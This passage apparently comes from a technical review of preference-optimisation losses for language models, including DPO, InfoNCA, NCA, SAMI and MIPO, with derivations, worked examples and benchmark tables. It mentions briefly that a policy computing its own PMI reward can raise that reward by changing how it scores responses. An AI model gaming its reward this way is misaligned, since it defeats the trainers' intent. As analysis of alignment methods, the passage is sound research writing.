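MIO has the best score on five benchmarks, but by at most 0.14 points. On AQuA-RAT, its lead of 0.03 points is smaller than the 0.39 points that one more correct answer would add on the 254-question test set. The scores on Hendrycks MATH are too close to zero to distinguish the methods. MIO's gains over DPO are larger on GSM8K (3.7 points) and AQuA-RAT (5.1 points). The table has no error bars, so the earlier caution about variation between random seeds applies here.

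DPO raised the GSM8K score by 4.2 points here. *InfoPO* reports that DPO lowered it by 6.4 points for Mistral-7B, also trained on UltraFeedback. The drop in mathematical performance that motivated both new losses evidently depends on the training setup.

The ICLR version adds two models. MIO comes first on seven of the eight benchmarks with Llama3-8B and on all eight with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On GSM8K it scores 56.86 with Llama3 and 75.39 with Qwen, against 54.38 and 73.46 for DPO. Its lead over the next-best method is at most 1.8 points on any benchmark, but coming first in 20 of 24 comparisons is better evidence than any single lead. The comparisons are not independent, since they involve only three starting models. They also do not show whether people would prefer MIO's responses in general, which is what training on UltraFeedback is meant to achieve.

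As with InfoPO, the experiments don't isolate the estimator's effect, because MIO also averages over tokens and has a separate term that raises the chosen response's likelihood.

### Whether RLHF can add capabilities

Lv and colleagues also conclude that RLHF can't give a model reasoning abilities that its base model lacks. They say a model can answer a question if it gives the correct answer a probability above zero. The chosen model reweights the reference model's probabilities, so an answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability however high its reward. They offer this as an explanation for experiments by Yang Yue and colleagues, who reported that the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning mostly stayed within what the base model could already produce.

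A language model's softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so by this definition the base model can already answer every question, and so can a model with random weights. The conclusion is then true only because no training method could add anything. The assumption about the chosen model doesn't restrict that model either, because any distribution is a reweighting of a reference model that gives every response some probability.

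The probability of the correct answer is what matters in practice, and RLHF's optimal policy can change it greatly. Suppose the base model gives the correct answer one time in a million, and that answer's reward is 1 higher than every other answer's. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the answer's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to about 2%. With $\beta=0.05$, the probability exceeds 99%.

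The ICLR version replaces the original corollary with a new theorem in response to the softmax objection. The theorem states that the DV objective's training signal for a response shrinks at least in proportion to the policy's probability of giving it. The proof still assumes that the reference model gives the response zero probability, so that it never appears in the data. If the response is in the data as a chosen response, the result fails for DPO. When each response has its own adjustable score, as in the theorem's setup, DPO raises the chosen response's score with a gradient of magnitude $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is $\beta/2$ at the start of training, however unlikely the response is.

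The proof also covers a separately trained reward model, as in RLHF, and gives a signal of exactly zero. The calculation gives zero for every response, rare or not, including those that RLHF does teach, because the policy appears nowhere in the objective.

RLHF does struggle to learn very unlikely answers, but for a simpler reason. It learns from responses that the policy generates, and if an answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being generated, a thousand attempts have a 0.1% chance of producing it. DPO can avoid this because its chosen responses can come from a stronger model, as many do in UltraFeedback.

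## Noise contrastive alignment: InfoNCE with rewards and many responses

InfoNCE can train a language model without any claim about mutual information, because its critic also learns a density ratio. In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) choose the two distributions so that this ratio is the one preference training needs, the optimal policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. Their method, InfoNCA, handles any number of responses to a prompt and learns from numerical rewards, such as the 0-to-10 scores GPT-4 gave the four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt.

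### Picking out the optimal policy's response

The optimal policy is still $\pi^*(y|x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}/Z(x)$, but the KL coefficient is now $\alpha$, and $\beta$ only scales the implicit reward. Suppose someone draws one response from $\pi^*$ and $K-1$ from the reference model, then shuffles them. Let $z$ be the position of the response from $\pi^*$. For a given $z$, the probability of the whole list is

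$$\pi^*(y_z|x)\prod_{i\ne z}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i|x)=\frac{\pi^*(y_z|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_z|x)}\prod_{i=1}^{K}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i|x).$$

The last product is the same for every $z$, and all positions are equally likely in advance. Bayes' rule therefore leaves only the ratios, and $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$P(z\,|\,x,y_1,\dots,y_K)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_z)/\alpha}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{r(x,y_i)/\alpha}}.$$

This is a softmax of the rewards, in which we exponentiate each reward and divide by the sum of the exponentials. We can compute it from the rewards alone, without sampling from $\pi^*$, the policy that training is meant to find.

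The trainable policy makes its own prediction of $z$ from the implicit rewards $u_i=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i|x)}$. The InfoNCA loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log q_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}.$$

Chen and colleagues reach this form by rewriting the expected loss so that all $K$ responses come from the reference model, each weighted by $e^{r_i/\alpha}/Z(x)$, and then estimating $Z(x)$ from the same $K$ responses. The estimate doesn't change the optimum, because the loss on every list is lowest when $q_i=p_i$. This holds wherever the responses come from, so it doesn't matter much that those in UltraFeedback came from other models.

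### An example with four responses

Suppose GPT-4 scores four responses 8, 7, 6 and 4, and $\alpha=1$. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so each $q_i$ is 0.25. The derivative of the loss with respect to $u_i$ is $q_i-p_i$, which gives these initial pushes:

| Reward | Target $p_i$ | Initial push on the implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.657 | +0.407 |
| 7 | 0.242 | −0.008 |
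| 6 | 0.089 | −0.161 |
| 4 | 0.012 | −0.238 |

The second-best response hardly moves, because its target share is already close to a quarter. If it were the rejected response in the pair, DPO would push it down as hard as it would push the worst response.

The loss starts at $\log 4=1.386$ and can fall to 0.888, the entropy of the target. The paper says the loss reaches zero, but only its KL term does. At the minimum, the implicit rewards of the other three responses are 1, 2 and 4 below that of the best response.

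A smaller $\alpha$ sharpens the target. With $\alpha=0.1$, the best response gets a probability of 0.99995. Chen and colleagues used $\alpha=0.01$ by default, which turns a lead of 0.1 points into odds of 22,000 to 1. Unless they rescaled the scores first, InfoNCA mostly used them to find the best of the four responses, and the sizes of the gaps hardly mattered.

### Two sampling accounts of DPO

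With two responses and $\alpha\to0$, the target puts all its probability on the response with the higher reward, and the loss becomes the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(u_w-u_l)$. Chen and colleagues derive DPO as a special case this way. We can also get DPO without the limit, by recording which response came from $\pi^*$ instead of using the posterior probability. This is the earlier case of pairing a strong model's answer with a weak one's, with $\pi^*$ as the strong model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the weak one.

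The usual derivation of DPO instead assumes that both responses come from the reference model and that a labeller picks between them according to the Bradley–Terry model. With $\alpha=1$, the probability that the first response is chosen is $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$ in both cases. A flexible enough policy therefore learns the same margins, although the data are quite different. Suppose 20% of the reference model's responses are good, with reward $\log 4$, and the rest have reward 0. Half of the optimal policy's responses are then good.

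| | One draw from $\pi^*$, one from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | Two draws from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Good among chosen responses | 50% | 29.6% |
| Good among rejected responses | 20% | 10.4% |
| Pairs with exactly one good response | 50% | 32% |
| Chance that the good one is chosen in such a pair | 80% | 80% |
| Information in the label | 0.096 nats | 0.062 nats |

If it fitted the data perfectly, DPO with $\beta=1$ would produce a policy that gives good responses 50% of the time with either dataset. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses would produce one that gives good responses 50% of the time with the first dataset and 29.6% with the second.

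The quantity $\log2-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is a lower bound on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is 0.223 nats here, when the two responses are independent draws from $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The bound can fail when both responses are drawn from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and then labelled. For example, if 90% of the reference model's responses are good and the reward gap is very large, the KL divergence is about 0.105 nats, but $\log2-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ can approach 0.125. So one can't tell from the loss alone whether the bound holds.

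Both accounts extend to more than two responses. The Bradley–Terry model becomes the Plackett–Luce model, in which the labeller picks the best of $K$ responses with softmax probabilities. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this model to derive a loss for one chosen response and several rejected ones. This loss is the same as the InfoNCA loss when the target distribution puts all its probability on the chosen response.

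### What comparisons leave undetermined

InfoNCA compares responses only with each other, so adding the same number to every $u_i$ does not change the loss. Its solution is $u_i=r_i/\alpha+C(x)$ for an arbitrary function $C$ of the prompt. As with InfoNCE, the loss determines the density ratio only up to a factor that depends on the prompt.

Because of this factor, the response chosen for a language model to learn from can lose probability under InfoNCA, as it does under DPO. Subtracting 5 from every implicit reward in the example with four responses leaves the loss unchanged, but with $\beta=1$ it reduces each response's probability to 0.7% of its previous value. The lost probability goes to responses that aren't in the list, and the loss has no term that would bring it back.

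If training covered every possible response, the ambiguity would disappear, because a policy's probabilities must sum to one. Chen and colleagues prove that InfoNCA and their second method, NCA, have the same optimal policy given unlimited data and model capacity. They also say that only NCA guarantees a nonnegative implicit reward for the best response. With $\beta=1$, both optimal policies are $\pi^*$, so this difference can't exist at the optimum. It arises because real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt.

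### An absolute zero

NCA asks about one response at a time. A response comes from $\pi^*$ or from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with equal probability, and the task is to tell which. The probability that it came from $\pi^*$ is $\sigma\big(\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\big)$, and the policy predicts it with $\sigma(u)$. An implicit reward of zero now has a definite meaning, which is that the two sources are equally likely. For $K$ scored responses the loss is

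$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[p_i\log\sigma(u_i)+\frac1K\log\sigma(-u_i)\Big].$$

The first term raises each implicit reward in proportion to its target share, and the second lowers them all. For the list of four, the loss is lowest when $e^{u_i}=4p_i$, or 2.63, 0.97, 0.36 and 0.05. The gaps between the implicit rewards are the same as in InfoNCA, but their level is now fixed.

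For a preference pair with all of the target probability on the chosen response, the NCA loss becomes $-\log\sigma(u_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-u_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-u_l)$. Since $-\log\sigma(-u)=\log(1+e^{u})$, this is the MIO loss, except that MIO averages over tokens. Chen and colleagues derived it without mutual information. The experiments with MIO are therefore also evidence about NCA.

Estimating $Z(x)$ from a few responses does more harm in NCA than in InfoNCA. Since $e^{u_i}=Kp_i$ can't exceed $K$, NCA with $\beta=1$ can't teach the policy to give a response more than $K$ times its reference probability. With preference pairs drawn from the reference model, NCA trains the policy to imitate the chosen responses, as MIO does. In the example with two labelled reference draws, the policy would produce a good response 29.6% of the time, not 50%. The proof that NCA finds $\pi^*$ requires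 the exact $Z(x)$.

Ryu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by adding another possible answer to the multiple-choice test. In their version, which they call InfoNCE-anchor, some lists contain no positive at all, and the classifier must recognise them. If $\nu$ is the prior weight of this anchor class relative to each of the others, the predicted probabilities are

$$P(\text{no positive})=\frac{\nu}{\nu+\sum_j e^{u_j}},\qquad P(z=i)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{\nu+\sum_j e^{u_j}}.$$

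The constant $\nu$ stays the same when the scores change, so it fixes their absolute level. With the NCA scores above and $\nu=1$, the anchor class has probability $1/(1+4)$, or 20%. Lowering every score by 5 would raise that probability to 97%, which the loss would penalise.

Setting $\nu=0$ gives InfoNCE, and setting $K=1$ and $\nu=1$ gives the single-response classification behind NCA. The two methods of Chen and colleagues therefore correspond to special cases of one family. An anchored loss with four responses would compare the responses directly with each other and with a fixed level.

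Ryu and colleagues found that the anchor helped when they used the value of the density ratio, but not when they trained an image encoder and discarded the critic. In predicting interactions between kinases and their target proteins, the AUROC (the chance that a true pair scores higher than a false one) was 0.80 with the anchor and 0.77 with the single-example version. On images, a linear classifier trained on the learned features reached 65.7% accuracy with the anchor, 66.0% with plain InfoNCE and 61.7% with the single-example version. The image result may not carry over to language models, because there the unknown factor determines how much probability the listed responses keep.

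### Experiments with InfoNCA and NCA

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback for one pass over the data. They ran DPO with three choices of pairs per prompt: the usual single pair, the best response paired with each of the other three, and all six pairs. MT-bench is a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. AlpacaEval here means the first version of that test. The last column shows human comparisons on MT-bench prompts.

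| Method | MT-bench | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Human win rate against DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.45 | 85.20 | – |
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, three pairs | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

InfoNCA has the best automatic scores, but the human raters liked DPO with three pairs about as much as either new method. Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage over the DPO variants to their methods' proven convergence to the optimal policy. This explanation seems unlikely. When $\beta$ is not 1, the policy that minimises InfoNCA is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/(\alpha\beta)}$. With their default of 0.01 for both coefficients, one extra point of reward would multiply a response's odds by $e^{10{,}000}$, and a single pass over the data can't have brought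 the policy close to that.

A separate test kept the best response and varied the number of others.

| | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA, MT-bench | 7.38 | 7.59 | 7.63 |
| InfoNCA, AlpacaEval | 90.7 | 90.2 | 92.4 |
| NCA, MT-bench | 7.32 | 7.33 | 7.52 |
| NCA, AlpacaEval | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.3 |

Adding more responses helped, but only slightly and not at every step. With two responses, InfoNCA scored almost the same as DPO, as expected, so its lead in the main comparison probably comes from the additional responses.

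NCA did best on reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained two models on preference pairs that included UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems, and tested them on eight benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 24.5 to 25.5 with DPO and to 35.7 with NCA. Nearly all of NCA's lead came from three sets of elementary word problems, and DPO scored higher on one of the two coding tests, 31.7 to 26.8. For the larger Mixtral-8×7B, DPO lowered the average from 56.3 to 50.1, while NCA raised it to 57.9. Chen and colleagues suggest that NCA did better because it made the chosen responses more likely, whereas DPO made them less likely. But they used $\beta=0.1$ for both losses, and the same value may not suit both.

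A study of speech synthesis shows how much this can matter. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained CosyVoice, which generates speech as a sequence of tokens. The chosen responses were human recordings and the rejected ones were the model's own output, so the pairs resemble those in the account with independent draws from two sources. The word error rate below measures how often a speech recogniser transcribed the generated speech incorrectly. It was 3.87% before training.

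| Loss | $\beta$ | Word error rate (%) | Change in log-likelihood of recordings, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 4.59 | −0.348 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 29.78 | −3.473 |
| NCA | 0.1 | 3.76 | +0.033 |
| NCA | 0.01 | 3.67 | +0.061 |

NCA was far less sensitive to $\beta$, and here its rising likelihoods accompanied better speech. When the chosen responses came from another speech model, Qwen3-TTS, DPO cut the error rate to 3.27%, compared with 3.62% for NCA, even though the chosen responses became less likely under DPO and more likely under NCA. A fall in chosen likelihood is therefore not a reliable sign of a worse model, and preventing that fall does not by itself explain NCA's gains in reasoning.

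### More negatives in later work

The ratio to the reference model matters in these losses. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with the policy's log-probability alone, InfoNCA's MT-bench score dropped to 4.65, below the starting model's. *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless removes the reference model. It uses the average log-probability per token, as SimPO does, and adds a term to control response length. The paper compares three ways of using several responses: matching a softmax of the rewards, as InfoNCA does; contrasting the best response with the rest; and contrasting all responses with above-average rewards with the others. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

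| Loss | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO (one negative) | 21.5 | 22.0 | 32.1 | 44.7 |
| Softmax of rewards | 20.4 | 22.8 | 30.2 | 42.8 |
| Best against the rest | 20.4 | 25.5 | 33.1 | 49.6 |
| Above average against the others | 22.8 | 25.6 | 32.5 | 49.7 |

The softmax version trailed SimPO on three of the four models, so more negatives did not guarantee a gain. The comparison is loose, though, because SimPO's scores come from an earlier paper and SimPO lacks the length term. Gupta and colleagues object to the softmax target because it leaves bad responses with some probability. In the example with four responses, the worst one keeps 1.2% of the target. But that share depends on $\alpha$, which is 1 in their formula and was 0.01 in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the softmax target approaches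 that of the best-against-the-rest loss, so those two rows differ mainly in $\alpha$.

Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) test the number of negatives more directly in *STAIF*. They trained models to follow instructions with many constraints, such as a required tone or format, using one good response and either one or three bad ones. Using three instead of one raised the share of prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met every constraint from 76.3% to 79.4% on IFEval and from 34.0% to 38.4% on the harder IFBench. Tulu3-8B improved by 3.6 and 3.4 points on the same benchmarks. These results come from single runs. The three negatives also answered different versions of the instruction, with half of its subjective constraints removed, all of them removed, and all of them reversed, respectively, so variety may have helped as much as number.

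Hong and colleagues justify the additional negatives by saying they tighten InfoNCE's lower bound on mutual information. To bound the mutual information between instructions and responses, the negatives would have to be responses to other instructions drawn at random. The negatives in STAIF are responses to deliberately altered versions of the same instruction. These are harder to tell from the good response and may well be more useful for training, but the resulting loss isn't a bound on that mutual information.

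## Objectives in which training does change the mutual information: SAMI, MIPO and InfoRM

Training can change how much information a policy's responses or a reward model's internal representation carry, although it can't raise the information in a stored preference dataset. SAMI and MIPO raise the information that responses carry about the instructions or prompts that produced them, without using preference labels. InfoRM uses preference labels and limits what a reward model's representation retains about the text.

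### SAMI: responses that reveal their principles

*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAMI, a method for training a model to follow written principles. One language model writes the principles and their opposites, which are combined into short lists called constitutions. Dialogue has four constitutions, because each can ask for either helpful or vague answers, and for either harmless or uncensored ones. SAMI is designed to raise $I(Y;G|X)$, the information that a response $Y$ carries about its constitution $G$ given the query $X$.

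For each query, the model writes one response under each of $K$ constitutions. SAMI then computes the log-probability of every response under every constitution. With two constitutions and a question about picking a lock, the matrix might look like this:

| | Response 1: call a locksmith | Response 2: how to pick the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution 1: harmless | −60 | −62 |
| Constitution 2: uncensored | −63 | −59 |

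Each response should be most probable under its own constitution, so the diagonal entries should be the largest. A softmax down either column gives the correct constitution a probability of 0.95. A softmax across the rows gives the correct response a probability of 0.88 under the first constitution and 0.98 under the second. The loss is the average of the cross-entropies in the two directions, here 0.061 nats.

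The contrast between constitutions is a valid InfoNCE bound:

$$I(Y;G|X)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j|x,g_j)}{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_\theta(y_j|x,g_k)}\right].$$

The factor $1/K$ in the denominator gives the constant $\log K$. The other constitutions had no influence on the response. If the $K$ constitutions for a query are always different, the draws are no longer independent. The bound still holds, but by the chain rule it applies to $I(Y;G|X)$ minus the information the response carries about which set of constitutions was drawn.

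The contrast between responses is looser because Fränken and colleagues drop a term from its ideal critic, which would divide each probability by the response's overall probability $p(y|x)$. They assume that this term is the same for all the sampled responses. But a long response usually has a lower probability than a short one under every constitution, so training has to raise the long response's probability further to make it the highest in its row. Dialogue responses grew longer during training, which Fränken and colleagues attribute to the normalisation across responses.

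Within one round, the stored responses don't change, so training only tightens the bound. But the critic is also the policy, so the updated policy generates different responses in the next round, which changes the mutual information. Each of SAMI's three rounds retrains the original model on responses from the latest version. The smaller models take only 2, 4 and 6 gradient steps in these rounds, and longer training can produce "gibberish".

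In the main dialogue experiment, GPT-4 judged which of two responses better followed a constitution that asked for both helpfulness and harmlessness. After three rounds of training, Mistral-7B beat its original version on 66% of helpfulness queries and 77% of harmlessness queries, with a correction for length. Against Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had ordinary instruction tuning, it won on 54% and 57%. Each test had 250 queries, so the standard error is about 3 points and the 54% is compatible with no difference.

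For summaries of Reddit posts, the results depended more on the model than on who wrote the principles:

| Model and principle writer | Win rate against original model (%) | Win rate against Mistral-7B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, principles by Mistral-7B-Instruct | 71 | 47 |
| Mistral-7B, principles by Claude Opus | 70 | 44 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, principles by Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63 | 65 |
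| Mixtral-8×7B, principles by Claude Opus | 62 | 68 |

Llama3-70B also learned from a varied list of principles, including writing like a pirate and using emojis. It won 60% of comparisons on principles from training and 63% on new ones. When it reasoned about the principles first, it won 68% and 67%, respectively.

The reported information is harder to interpret. Before training, the bound for dialogue was 1.27 on helpfulness queries and 1.91 on harmlessness queries. InfoNCE with four constitutions can't exceed 1.39 nats, or 2 bits, so if 1.91 is a four-way bound, it must be in bits. In that case, it was already possible to tell almost perfectly which constitution a response to a harmlessness query came from, and training could add at most 0.09 bits to the bound. Most of the improvement behind the 77% win rate would then have come from something the bound doesn't measure.

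*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024) compares SAMI with DPO on a wider range of tasks. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on responses from its stronger instruction-tuned version, after a first attempt to use its own responses. SAMI beat DPO at following principles in 57.5% of comparisons. Against supervised fine-tuning, SAMI won 58.2% of comparisons and DPO won 56.5%, so both improved on that baseline by about the same amount.

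### MIPO: rejected responses from other prompts

*Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026) keeps the DPO loss and changes the data. The chosen response is the model's answer to a prompt $x$. The rejected response is the same model's answer to another prompt, $x'$, picked at random, so nobody needs to compare the two responses.

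These rejected responses are sampled almost as a mutual-information bound requires. Let $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)=\sum_{x'}p(x')\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x')$ be the distribution of the reference model's responses across all prompts. If $x'$ is independent of $x$, the rejected response has this distribution for every $x$. The pair $(x,y_l)$ therefore comes from $p(x)\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, the product of the marginals, while $(x,y_w)$ comes from the joint distribution.

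In practice, MIPO requires $x'\neq x$. With $N$ equally likely prompts, the rejected responses then follow $\frac{N p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{N-1}$ rather than $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. The difference is negligible for thousands of varied prompts, but large for two.

Given the prompt, the two responses are independent draws, so the earlier result for pairs from a strong and a weak model applies, with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ as the strong source and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ as the weak one. If we shuffle the two responses, the probability that $y_1$ is the real answer to $x$ is

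$$\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\right).$$

Each logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, $\mathrm{PMI}(x;y)$, between the prompt and a response under the reference model. At the minimum of the DPO loss, the implicit rewards of any two responses differ by as much as their PMIs. An implicit reward can therefore differ from the PMI only by a term $a(x)$ that depends on the prompt:

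$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}=\mathrm{PMI}(x;y)+a(x).$$

Solving for the policy and making its probabilities sum to one gives

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\mathrm{PMI}(x;y)/\beta}.$$

This is also the policy that RLHF would find if its reward were the PMI.

Nam and colleagues are careful to say that the PMI is the base model's, not the trained policy's. The loss bounds the information in the base model's responses, which training can't change. But the policy's own information does rise at the optimum. PMI can also be written as $\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|y)}{p(x)}$, where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|y)$ is the probability of the prompt given the response. Averaged over the policy's own responses, this is Barber and Agakov's lower bound on $I_\pi(X;Y)$, the information between prompts and the policy's responses. The optimal policy maximises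 this average minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, and the reference model itself would score $I_{\mathrm{ref}}(X;Y)$. Therefore

$$I_{\pi^*}(X;Y)\;\ge\;I_{\mathrm{ref}}(X;Y)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

So unless the policy stays the same, its responses carry more information about their prompts than before.

### An example with two prompts

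Suppose two equally likely prompts ask for the capitals of France and Italy. For France, the reference model answers "Paris" 50% of the time, "Rome" 10% of the time and "I'm not sure" 40% of the time. For Italy, the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" are reversed. Averaged over both prompts, the three answers have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. The table shows what happens for the France prompt if the rejected responses come from the exact product of the marginals.

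| Answer | Reference probability | PMI (nats) | Optimal policy, $\beta=1$ | Optimal policy, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.658 | 0.995 |
| Rome | 0.10 | −1.10 | 0.026 | below 0.001 |
| I'm not sure | 0.40 | 0 | 0.316 | 0.005 |

The mutual information between prompt and answer rises from 0.146 nats to 0.363 with $\beta=1$ and to 0.690 with $\beta=0.1$, just under the maximum of $\log 2$. If MIPO excludes the original prompt, every rejected response to the France question is about Italy. The optimal reward for "Paris" is then $\log(0.5/0.1)=1.61$ instead of 0.51, and the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.86 with $\beta=1$.

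With many prompts, PMI mainly separates specific answers from generic ones. If $N$ prompts are equally likely, PMI can't exceed $\log N$, and it reaches this limit when only one prompt could have led to the response. Most detailed answers to varied prompts are probably close to the limit, so the formula hardly distinguishes between them and mostly lowers the probability of answers that would fit many prompts.

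### Experiments with MIPO

Nam and colleagues first tested MIPO on personalisation, where a prompt contains a question and a description of the user's preferences. The rejected response is generated from the same question with another user's description or with none. A larger model from the same family judged the outputs against responses that people had chosen or, on one of the three tests, against personalised answers from GPT-4o. The table shows win rates averaged over the three tests. "Prompting" means giving the untrained model the user's description, and the PPO column shows results for PPO with the trained policy's own PMI as the reward.

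| Model | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO on own PMI | SAMI | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.6 | 77.5 | 78.6 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.4 | 84.4 | 78.6 | 89.8 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.3 | 45.1 | 36.3 | 66.1 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.9 | 61.1 | 63.3 | 70.6 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0 | 69.6 | 68.6 | 71.0 | 71.4 |

MIPO clearly improves on prompting for the smaller models, but its lead over SAMI is small except on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The comparison also slightly favours MIPO, because its figure for each test comes from the method of generating rejected responses that scored best on that test. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best method combined a PMI reward with scores from a language-model judge and reached 76.3%.

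The PPO variant is the most literal attempt to maximise the policy's information, and it did worst on three of the five models. Nam and colleagues suggest that the base model's PMI is a better target because it is harder to exploit. This is plausible because a policy that computes its own reward can raise that reward by changing how it scores responses. However, the comparison also changes the training algorithm from DPO to PPO.

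The win rate depends heavily on the choice of rejected responses. On Multifaceted Bench, one of the personalisation tests, prompting gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a win rate of 39.3%. Training with answers to other users' questions as the rejected responses raised it to 40.9%, while answers to the same question given another user's description raised it to 56.0%, and answers given no description raised it to 74.6%. A model can reject an answer to a different question without using information about the user. Random strings of characters are even easier to reject, and they gave a win rate of 34.5%, lower than prompting.

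Nam and colleagues also tried MIPO on two sets of mathematics problems and two of multiple-choice science questions, using answers to other questions as the rejected responses. Supervised fine-tuning used the same chosen responses. The last column shows results for reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | MIPO | Correctness reward |
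|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7 | 35.5 | 45.3 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 71.3 | 76.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.6 | 66.9 | 75.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 | 85.4 | 87.9 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.7 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 90.4 |

MIPO raised the average score for every model, although only Llama-3.2-1B gained more than 3 points. It beat training with a correctness reward on four models, but that baseline looks poorly tuned. Training with that reward cut Qwen2.5-3B's GSM8K score from 84.5% to 69.8%, when rewarding correct answers should not lower accuracy.

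### Specific answers can still be wrong

Mutual information doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Among questions about capitals, "Canberra" and "Sydney" both identify the question about Australia, so both can have a high PMI. If the reference model in the two-prompt example had usually answered "Rome" for France and "Paris" for Italy, MIPO would have made it more confidently wrong, with the same gain in information. The improvement in mathematics therefore needs another explanation. Perhaps a small model often gives vague or irrelevant answers, and making it stick to the question also makes it right more often.

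SAMI has the same problem. Responses that did the opposite of every constitution, or marked each one with its own meaningless word, would carry as much information about the constitution as responses that obeyed it. SAMI works only because the original model already connects principles with suitable behaviour, at least weakly. It trains the model to follow the harmful constitutions as well as the harmless ones, and Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that this could help people train models on harmful principles.

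*UpSkill* (2026) uses a mutual-information reward to make a model's repeated attempts at a problem more varied. It reports that on GSM8K this reward alone raised Qwen's pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, by 5.2%, compared with 3.8% for a correctness reward alone. The method worked best with both rewards. Variety can evidently help find a correct answer, but it doesn't show which attempt is correct.

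### RMiPO: information as a weight on preference pairs

Combining PMI with preference labels avoids some of these problems, because the labels determine which response to favour. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, do this in a method called RMiPO. Their "response-level mutual information" is the PMI between a prompt and one response under the current policy, $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_\theta(y)}$, where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability of the response without the prompt. Let $\Delta$ be the PMI of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. RMiPO uses SimPO's average log-probabilities as rewards, and requires the chosen response to lead by

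$$\gamma=\gamma_{\min}+(\gamma_{\max}-\gamma_{\min})\,e^{-\max(0,\Delta)}.$$

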